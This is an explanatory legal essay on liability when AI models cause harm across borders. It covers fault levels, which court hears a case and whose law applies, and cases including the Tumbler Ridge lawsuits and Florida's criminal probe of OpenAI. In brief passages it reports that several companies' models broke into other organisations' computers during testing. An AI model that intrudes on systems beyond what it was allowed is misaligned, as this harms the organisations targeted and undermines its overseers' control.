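# AI harm across borders: criminal intent, negligence and whose law applies to a model used worldwide

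## What has to be decided when an AI model made in one country does harm in another?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train and run AI models that people use in almost every country. When a model's output injures someone abroad, lawyers have to draw on several bodies of law at once. Criminal law determines whether the state may punish anybody, and tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, determines whether somebody owes the victim money. Because more than one country is involved, lawyers also need private international law, or "conflict of laws". *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the EU's rules, defines this as the rules that determine which country's law applies to a cross-border private relationship, such as a contract or a tort. Legislators wrote most of this law without AI in mind. Each country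 also has its own conflict rules, although the EU states share a common set, as Twigg-Flesner points out in *Private International Law*.

Even a small harm, involving one person and one company, can raise the questions of which country's courts should hear the case and which country's law should apply. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, because the chatbot had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further.

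The harm can be very large. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account the previous June after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have since brought 41 lawsuits in California (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

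### Four questions that people run together

Public debate about AI liability tends to treat whether a company should answer for harm its model does as a single question. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another organisation's computers during testing. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story, collects some of the reactions. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would pursue people who built such models intending to commit a crime. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed giving AI companies a "liability exemption". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage.

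These three remarks are compatible, though they sound like rival positions. Patel was talking about criminal investigations and the most blameworthy state of mind. An exemption from liability would matter most in lawsuits for damages, where nobody has to prove that the company meant any harm. The tiger owner in Nelson's remark did not want the tiger to bite anyone but knew that it could. None of the remarks addresses the further problems that arise when the victim is in another country.

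Four things have to be decided separately: what fault the accuser must prove, which court may hear the case, whose law that court applies, and whether the winner can enforce the result in the country where the company keeps its staff and money. Specialists treat the last three as a set, which the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL) calls the "traditional trilogy" of the field. WIPO's *When Private International Law Meets Intellectual Property Law*, a guide for judges from the UN's intellectual property agency, takes them in the same order. A claimant cannot know what degree of fault she must prove until she knows whose law the court will apply. Criminal courts almost never apply another country's criminal code, so in a criminal case the choice of court nearly always settles whose law applies.

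The Tumbler Ridge litigation raises all four questions. On fault, the plaintiffs allege negligence, and OpenAI replies that it had no duty to warn anyone. On the court, OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, whose interest in the tragedy it says "far outweighs" California's (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was based in California. They add that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. That point concerns whose law applies, but they make it to keep the case in a California court. On enforcement, a California judgment would bind the company where it has its headquarters, while a US court would have to recognize a Canadian judgment before the winners could seize anything there.

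Canadian courts have reached different results in two copyright disputes over AI models trained in the United States. When a group of news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario, the company argued that Canadian copyright law did not reach training on US servers and that the Ontario court had no power over the dispute. Justice Kimmel held in November 2025 that the reach of the copyright statute should be decided later in the case and was no reason to refuse to hear it, as Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026) explains. Ontario's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal a year later, according to the Brandon Sun's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Within two weeks, the Federal Court struck out a class action by authors against Meta because the copying and training had taken place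 in the US, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). Copyright is more strictly tied to territory than the law of personal injury, so these outcomes are a weak guide to how a court would decide a claim for a death. But whether a court may hear the case and whether its country's law covers what happened would still be separate questions.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "jurisdiction", which has at least four meanings according to the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, writing about the Ontario ruling: a court's power over a type of dispute, its power over the parties, the territorial reach of a statute, and a court's willingness to make orders that take effect abroad. He notes that the tests overlap but the analysis for each is different.

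### Criminal cases, civil claims and regulators' actions

One event can lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit and a regulator's investigation, and the three can end differently without contradicting one another.

| | Criminal case | Civil claim | Regulator's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Usually a public prosecutor, for the state | Whoever suffered the loss, or the family of a person who died | An authority with powers under a particular statute |
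| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt in common-law countries; in France, the deep personal conviction of the judges and jurors | More likely than not in common-law countries; some civil-law countries, such as Germany, ask for more | Depends on the statute; often close to the civil standard |
| What can follow | Prison for individuals; fines and restrictions for companies | Compensation, sometimes a court order to do or stop something | Fines, and orders to correct, restrict or withdraw a product |

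The difference in the standard of proof can decide a case by itself. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a company's carelessness caused a death, the family should win in an American civil court, but a criminal jury should acquit on the same evidence, whatever level of carelessness the crime requires. A lawsuit can therefore succeed even if a prosecution fails, and paying damages doesn't prove that a company committed a crime.

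Who brings a case does not reliably show whether it is civil or criminal. *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) describes a suit brought by a government, but it is a civil claim in a foreign court, so nobody can go to prison as a result. In France and several other countries, a victim can join a criminal prosecution and claim compensation in the same proceedings.

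Unlike prosecutors and claimants, regulators can often act without a victim. The EU AI Act relies on what EAPIL's *The EU AI Act and Private International Law* (2024) calls "a dense public enforcement scheme", in which national authorities monitor the market. These authorities can act on a missing risk assessment before anyone is harmed. Any fine goes into public funds, so an injured person who wants compensation still has to sue.

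Some lawmakers want to combine these routes. US senators from both parties have pressed for both civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Australia's government plans mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI companies, with a new regulator and large penalties. Avinash Singh, a Sydney criminal lawyer interviewed in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), says the plan includes a "failure to prevent" offence for cases where AI causes harm without human intent or negligence. If the offence takes that form, a company could be charged with a crime for conduct that in most countries leads at worst to a lawsuit or a regulator's fine.

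### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The most widely used ranking in the United States comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wrote this part mainly for legislatures, which they wanted to replace vague words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms. Many states did so. The Pennsylvania legislature's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, has the same four levels, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Civil law and regulation add two more levels, and a driver's state of mind can fall at any of the six.

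*Purpose* is the highest level, where the person wants the result, as when a driver steers at a cyclist to hit him. *Knowledge* means the person is practically certain of the result, whether or not he wants it. A driver who flees the police through a packed street market may not want to hurt anyone, but he knows he will hit somebody.

*Recklessness* means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming. *Gross negligence* means failing to notice a risk that is just as serious, when that failure departs seriously from the care a reasonable person would take. An example is a driver who watches a film on his phone while passing a school at home time and doesn't see the children on the crossing.

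*Simple negligence* is an ordinary lapse, such as when a driver looks down at the heater controls a moment too long and runs into the car in front. *Strict liability*, at the bottom of the scale, requires no fault. If a car's brakes fail because of a hidden manufacturing flaw and a pedestrian is injured, the manufacturer has to pay the pedestrian even if its inspectors did everything they reasonably could.

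The Model Penal Code's term "negligence" is misleading because it requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which puts it on the gross negligence step. The driver with the heater controls would not be negligent under the Code, though he would almost certainly lose a civil suit. The claim that "negligence is not a crime" can therefore be true of simple negligence and false of gross negligence in the same country. US law punishes some negligence too, particularly where someone has died.

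Recklessness requires awareness of the risk and gross negligence does not, so a company's internal records matter. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police. If the plaintiffs are right, people inside the company had noticed a risk, which is more than a negligence claim requires. Under the Code, proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who has to show negligence can do so by showing recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

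Other legal systems divide the levels of fault differently. Civil-law countries recognise conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*, under which a person who foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts it has acted intentionally. Some conduct that an American lawyer would call reckless therefore counts there as intentional. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), most countries' tort law includes both negligence and strict liability, but countries differ considerably in how widely they apply strict liability. Strict liability also exists in criminal law, chiefly for minor offences such as speeding, where in many places a driver is guilty even if his speedometer was broken.

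### Why a hosted model is hard to place

The rules that decide which courts can hear a case and which law applies usually start from where the defendant lives, where the act happened, or where the victim was hurt. For a defective car, these places are few and easy to find. For a hosted model, which runs on computers the company controls and is used over the internet, they can be in several different countries. Engineers may train the model in one country and run it on servers in a second, for a company with its headquarters in a third. The user may be in a fourth, and the injured person, who may not be the user, in a fifth.

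The problem of deciding whose law applies is older than AI. *A Vision for the Future of Private International Law and the Internet* (2019) gives the example of a person in Canada who emails someone in China about the activities of a person in Romania, which makes three countries' laws relevant. In a passage that Sookman quotes, Canada's Supreme Court listed the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user as possible connections to a country, and said their weight varies from case to case. For AI systems, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly lists where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer or deployer is, and where the affected people are.

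Server location is probably the weakest of these connections, since a company can move its computing to another country without the user noticing. Okamura, Yatsunami and colleagues (2026), in *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations*, point out that cloud systems may also split data into fragments held in different places. They propose that the law the parties chose for their contract should also govern claims over leaks. That could work between a company and its customer, but it is harder to justify applying that law to a bystander who never agreed to the contract.

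Often a second company builds a product on the developer's model and offers it to users. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States, which anyone can download and run. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm is the clearer target for a claim in its own country, while the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

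The evidence may also be far from the injury. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI has argued that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. Both sides have a point, because evidence of what happened at the school and evidence of what happened inside the company are in different countries.

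A bodily injury at least has a definite location, which a leak of personal data or damage to a reputation may not.

### The Lyon example

A US company trains a chatbot in California and runs it on servers there. A user in Lyon, France, asks the chatbot how much of a drug to take. The chatbot gives the wrong dose, and he takes it and dies.

In version A, nobody at the company had tested the model for dosing errors.

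In version B, the company's testers had found the error in 3 of 10,000 conversations, and a manager released the model anyway.

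## What must a US prosecutor prove against an AI company?

To convict the company in the Lyon example, a US prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company did something the criminal law forbids, that this caused the user's death, and that somebody at the company had the state of mind (mens rea) the crime requires. Releasing a chatbot is legal and nobody at the company wanted the user to die, so most of the argument would be about mens rea.

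In the United States, each state defines its own crimes, including nearly all forms of homicide, while Congress defines federal crimes on subjects such as drugs, fraud and pollution. What a prosecutor must prove therefore depends on the statute she uses.

### Recklessness and negligence

Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness and negligence both require a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, and they differ only in whether the person was aware of the risk. The Code doesn't give a number for "substantial", so jurors must weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and what the person was trying to achieve. A surgeon may attempt an operation that kills one patient in five if the patients would die without it. A man who fires a rifle at a passing train for fun is reckless even if the chance of hitting anybody is only one in a thousand. Every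 AI developer knows that its model sometimes gives wrong answers, so if awareness of some risk were enough, releasing any model would be reckless. A case is more likely to depend on why the company took the risk and what it did to reduce it.

Under the Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life." A negligent killing is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. If a statute mentions no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where the legislature has explicitly made it one. Some large states, including California and Florida, never adopted this scheme and use older wording, which their courts have had to interpret.

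### Federal crimes usually require knowledge

Congress never adopted the Code either, and many federal criminal statutes mention no state of mind. When a statute doesn't, federal courts presume that Congress meant to punish only people who knew the facts that made their conduct wrong. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man had posted violent messages about his estranged wife on Facebook. The trial judge let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because that test required only negligence.

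A prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the facts, but usually not that he knew he was breaking the law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to AI and criminal liability for practising lawyers, notes that some statutes, such as those on export controls, require both. Prosecutors can also rely on "willful blindness". Under the Supreme Court's 2011 *Global-Tech* decision, the accused must have believed that a fact was very probably true and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so merely failing to investigate is not enough.

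In the Lyon case, a federal prosecutor would also struggle to find a suitable statute. Federal law has no general crime of causing a death through carelessness, and the federal manslaughter statute applies only in places such as federal land and American ships.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

When a chatbot's user commits a crime, a prosecutor may accuse the company of aiding and abetting it. A helper is as guilty as the person who commits the crime, so the law demands strong proof of the helper's mental state (mens rea). The helper must do something to further the crime and, according to Just Security, must generally do it with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Knowing that customers might misuse a service is not enough.

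Knowledge still matters because it is often the best evidence of intent. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal that ended in gunfire, the Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, fully aware of what it involves, intends to help it. The Court declined to say whether this applies to someone whose help is incidental, such as a gun-shop owner who knows a customer is a criminal and does not care what he does with the gun. An AI company that sells the same chatbot to everyone is closer to the shop owner than to a partner in the drug deal, and it usually knows much less about its customers than the shop owner does.

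### How a company can be guilty

A company has no mind of its own, so courts look to the minds of its employees. In the leading case, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway and its assistant traffic manager had illegally paid rebates to favoured customers. The Supreme Court rejected the railway's argument that it could not be guilty of a crime its employee had committed. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of his job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company.

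A prosecutor must therefore prove that at least one employee had the required state of mind, but does not have to charge that employee. Some federal courts have also let juries combine what several employees knew. This could matter in an AI case, where a tester might know how often a model gets doses wrong and a product manager might know how many users ask about medicines. Other courts have been wary of this approach, particularly when the crime requires intent, because combining what employees knew does not show that any of them had that intent.

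Many states follow the Model Penal Code and set a stricter standard of corporate liability. For serious crimes, their prosecutors must prove that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct.

Just Security also suggests that courts may treat an AI agent like an employee, and ask whether it acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. That would make prosecution much easier. But the rule in *New York Central* transfers a human employee's guilt to the company, and a model has no guilt to transfer unless a court first decides that software can have mens rea, which no US court appears to have done.

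### Where carelessness is enough

State homicide law is the main exception to the rules about knowledge and intent. In New York, criminally negligent homicide is a felony. In California, a person commits involuntary manslaughter by causing a death "without due caution and circumspection", which the courts interpret as gross negligence. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". The parents of Zane Shamblin, who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a civil suit that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, committed manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Only a prosecutor can bring that charge in a criminal court.

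Companies can be convicted under such laws. In November 2018 a worn metal hook, nearly a century old, broke on a transmission line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility. The break started a fire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire.

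PG&E's guilty plea is good evidence that a US court can convict a company of homicide even if nobody there wanted or expected a death. It doesn't show that an ordinary mistake is enough, because PG&E admitted gross negligence on the manslaughter counts and recklessness on the fire count. The plea also meant that no trial jury tested the case. The court fined the company about $3.5 million, the legal maximum, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

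Congress has made ordinary negligence a crime in a few statutes. One, from the steamboat era, makes it a felony for a ship's officers to cause a death through neglect. BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts under it in 2012, one for each worker who died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Another is the Clean Water Act, under which a railway supervisor in Alaska was convicted after a digger on his project struck an oil pipeline beside a river. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999, holding that ordinary negligence was enough. Each of these statutes covers a particular hazard, and none covers AI.

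Some "public-welfare offences", which protect the public from dangers such as bad food and medicines, require no proof of fault, and executives can be personally convicted of them. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with tens of thousands of employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses, and Park said he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug statute because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two executives whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew about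 the contamination.

The *Park* rule would apply to an AI executive only under a statute that creates this kind of offence. The food and drug statute also covers medical devices, so it might apply to a company that sold software for dosing patients. It would be harder to apply to a general chatbot.

### Ford, Uber and a dog owner

Prosecutors have rarely used homicide law against the makers of a technology. In 1978 three young women died in Indiana when a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind and the car's fuel tank caught fire. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security, the prosecutors' theory was that executives knew the tank was dangerous and chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

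Ford's acquittal is limited evidence of what juries think about dangerous designs. The relevant part of Indiana's law had taken effect only 41 days before the crash, so the jury had to decide whether Ford had been reckless during those weeks in failing to repair the car or warn its owners. The judge also excluded many of Ford's internal documents. The case did establish that a state could try a manufacturer for homicide over a product.

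In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received probation.

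Federal crash investigators, however, found that Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and they criticised the company's safety culture. The decision not to charge Uber therefore does not mean that the company had been careful. It was also one prosecutor's judgement and does not bind others. A chatbot that answers users directly has no equivalent of the safety driver, so prosecutors who wanted to bring charges would have to consider the company or the user.

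Just Security contrasts these cases with *People v. Knoller*, in which a Californian court treated disregard of a known danger as murder. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. Professionals had told Knoller to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. In 2007, California's Supreme Court held that a murder conviction for disregarding a danger requires proof that the accused was aware she was endangering someone's life. A trial judge applied that test the following year and reinstated Knoller's murder conviction.

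The warnings in *Knoller* concerned particular animals and a particular kind of attack. An AI company is in a similar position if people repeatedly tell it that its model is causing one specific, serious kind of harm, and it decides not to use an effective safeguard. Every developer receives many general warnings that AI is dangerous, and these would prove much less.

### Why Backpage's managers were convicted and FedEx was not

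Backpage and FedEx both had plenty of warning that criminals were using their services. Backpage was a classified advertising website that the US Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 prosecutors charged seven people who had created or run it, mainly under the Travel Act, which requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. Its chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted three more officers, although it convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of a money-laundering offence.

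FedEx had carried parcels for online pharmacies that sold controlled drugs to people no doctor had examined. Prosecutors charged the company in 2014, alleging that drug agents, regulators and Congress had repeatedly warned it, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies even after their owners were arrested. FedEx pleaded not guilty. Its trial before a judge began in 2016, and the government dropped the case after four days without explaining why. The judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended to help distribute them. He had also asked to hear from two drug agents who dealt regularly with the company and had never told it to stop.

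Just Security finds three differences between the Backpage and FedEx cases. First, Backpage's staff gave detailed help, editing ads to hide what was for sale and coaching advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Second, that help was useful only to people selling something illegal, whereas FedEx gave the pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else. Third, Backpage had built its business around prostitution ads, while online pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business. In each respect, Backpage's conduct is hard to explain unless its managers wanted the illegal trade to succeed.

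Two cases are a small sample, and a case the government drops sets no precedent. FedEx's competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so a company may pay a large sum even when the evidence of intent is doubtful.

On these criteria, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot resembles FedEx, while a firm that removed a model's safeguards and advertised it to fraudsters would resemble Backpage. The comparison is harder for detailed help. A chatbot can give each user advice as specific as anything Backpage's staff offered, but it does so automatically. An employee's changes to an ad are evidence of what that employee wanted, but if nobody at the company has read a model's answer, the detail in it is weak evidence of what anyone there wanted.

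The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly in civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the attack. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and had not done enough to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it applied the criminal law on aiding. Mexico had sued American gun makers, alleging that they knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through them. The Court again held unanimously that this did not amount to aiding the illegal sales.

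A plaintiff could answer that the platforms in *Taamneh* carried messages that other people had written, whereas a chatbot's maker supplies the words. That difference may matter a great deal in a negligence claim, but it does not prove intent.

Federal prosecutors currently seem to agree. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said developers of "neutral tools" who had no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software, but he also said the law was "technology neutral". His remarks do not bind state prosecutors.

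### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The most direct test of these rules so far began with a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and wounded six. The accused gunman, a student, Phoenix Ikner, faces two charges of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has described evidence that Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use, and when and where on campus he would find the most people.

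Uthmeier announced an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). On 21 April he announced a criminal investigation. He relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. He argued that a human who had given Ikner the same answers as ChatGPT would face a first-degree murder charge as a principal (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026). He also said that investigating a language model for possible crimes put his office in "uncharted territory".

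His office issued subpoenas the same month. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what they demanded:

- policies and internal training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm others or themselves
- policies and training materials from the same period on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes, with the date of every change
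- organisation charts of executives and senior managers on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting
- a list of the employees working on ChatGPT on those dates, with their roles
- everything the company had said publicly about the shooting

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026). She also said the company had volunteered information to the police and was still cooperating. OpenAI has since made related arguments in civil suits over the shooting, saying in one that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

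On 1 June the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, with ten counts that include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has "aided and abetted" mass shooters and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Some of this language overlaps with that of the criminal investigation, but the state can win the civil suit without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting.

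Prosecutors later extended the criminal investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot. By September Uthmeier was describing the inquiry in terms of what executives knew. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him asking, "What designs? What intentionality was there?" He expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

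At the same event, on 8 September, he proposed a new law under which a company could face criminal penalties when its AI system takes part in a crime. It would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes the system, including one with practical control over its design, training or safety settings. A convicted company could have to pay fines and compensate victims, accept a court-appointed monitor, or suspend its activity in Florida, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Legislators cannot consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

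The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office released no full text of the proposal and did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If they would not have to prove either, the law would create strict criminal liability for what a chatbot writes. If they would have to prove an intent to help the crime, the law would add little to existing Florida law. Either way, it could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the event.

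The civil suit has moved faster than the criminal case. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to the Florida court where the state had filed it (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. He cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems as evidence of danger (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists both the suit and this request as undecided. As of late October 2026, Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there.

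### Does the aiding theory work?

Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent. Florida's standard jury instructions require a helper to have consciously intended that the crime be committed. Someone who told a stranger when the student union was busiest, without knowing why he wanted to know, would not be guilty of murder. But if the stranger's questions had made his plan obvious, answering them would be evidence of intent. The chat logs might therefore show that a human in ChatGPT's place would have been guilty.

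But ChatGPT is not a person, and the company is guilty only if the prosecutor can show that someone who works there had the intent. Nothing Florida has published suggests that any employee knew of Ikner before the shooting, let alone wanted him to succeed. Proof that executives knew some users would plan violence would not satisfy the aiding rule either, because FedEx allegedly knew more than that about its pharmacies. On the public evidence, the charge of aiding murder looks very weak.

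Even knowledge of the particular user might not be enough. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs say that OpenAI employees had reviewed the future killer's conversations. But failing to call the police is different from acting to help a crime, and even more different from wanting the crime to happen.

Recklessness or negligence is a more plausible basis for a charge. Legal experts who spoke to the news agency AFP agreed, according to Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). One of them, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, said a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. The subpoenas suit this approach better than they suit the aiding theory. Policies on threats and records of when they changed can show what the company knew about a risk and how it responded,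 but they are unlikely to show that anyone wanted a massacre.

*Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) suggests that prosecutors are looking for evidence like that in a recent civil case against Meta in New Mexico. The jury heard that Meta had received repeated warnings about specific harms to children, had kept the design choices that contributed to them, and had misrepresented its products' safety to the public. Similar evidence against OpenAI could support a Florida charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require intent to help the gunman. The state would still have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, even though Ikner, if he is guilty, made his own decision to kill. Courts often treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation unless the accused could have foreseen it.

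### The death in Lyon

The user in Lyon committed no crime, so the company can't have aided one. The company could expect him to follow the chatbot's advice, and he did, so causation is also easier to prove than in a shooting. The table assumes that a prosecutor in California, where the company trained the model, has the power to bring a case over a death in France.

| Possible charge in California | State of mind the prosecutor must prove | Version A: nobody tested for dosing errors | Version B: testers found 3 errors in 10,000 and a manager released the model |
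|---|---|---|---|
| Murder by implied malice, as in *Knoller* | Awareness of endangering life, and disregard of the danger | No | Unlikely on these facts alone |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Gross negligence | Possible if careful developers would have tested | More plausible, but the company can argue that the risk was small and justified |

In version A, the company can say that nobody there knew of the problem. This defeats any charge that requires recklessness, but not one that requires gross negligence, which depends on whether a reasonable developer would have seen the danger. The prosecutor would ask what other developers test for and how this company presented its product. Florida alleges, for example, that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way of managing users' healthcare. A company that advertised its chatbot like that would find it hard to argue that it couldn't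 have foreseen a question about a dose. The reason for not testing also matters, because staff who never thought of dosing errors were at most negligent, while staff who discussed the danger and skipped the tests to meet a launch date knowingly took a risk.

In version B, the test report proves that the company knew of the risk, so the argument is about whether that risk was substantial and unjustifiable. The answer depends partly on whether one considers a single conversation, as the defence will, or a million, as the prosecutor will. If the testers' figure holds in real use, a user who asks about a dose has a 0.03% chance of getting the wrong one. Over 10,000 such conversations, the chance of at least one wrong dose is about 95%, and over a million the company should expect about 300 wrong doses.

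Having a large number of users does not by itself make the manager a criminal. Car and vaccine makers also know that their products will hurt someone among millions of customers. Whether a risk is justified or reckless depends mostly on the benefit of the product and the cost of making it safer. The manager would have a strong defense if the model gave fewer wrong doses than the websites people would otherwise consult, and if he had added a warning and told engineers to fix the error. The prosecutor would have a strong case if testers had told the manager that the errors could kill and that the company could block dosing questions within a day at almost no cost.

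Florida may try to avoid the argument about risk. According to CBS News, Uthmeier is working with the state's medical board on rules against chatbots that practise medicine without a licence. If a court accepted that a chatbot's answer about a dose was unlicensed medical practice, a prosecutor might not have to show that anyone at the company knew, or should have known, that the answer was wrong.

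## Where is carelessness enough for a criminal conviction?

A prosecutor in California would have to prove gross negligence to convict anyone of involuntary manslaughter over the death in Lyon. In Germany, Japan and Italy, courts can convict a person of causing a death through simple negligence, the kind of lapse that in the United States usually leads only to a lawsuit. France allows such convictions for companies, and for individuals who cause a death directly. England and Canada usually require a much worse lapse, but their courts can convict companies of homicide, which German courts cannot.

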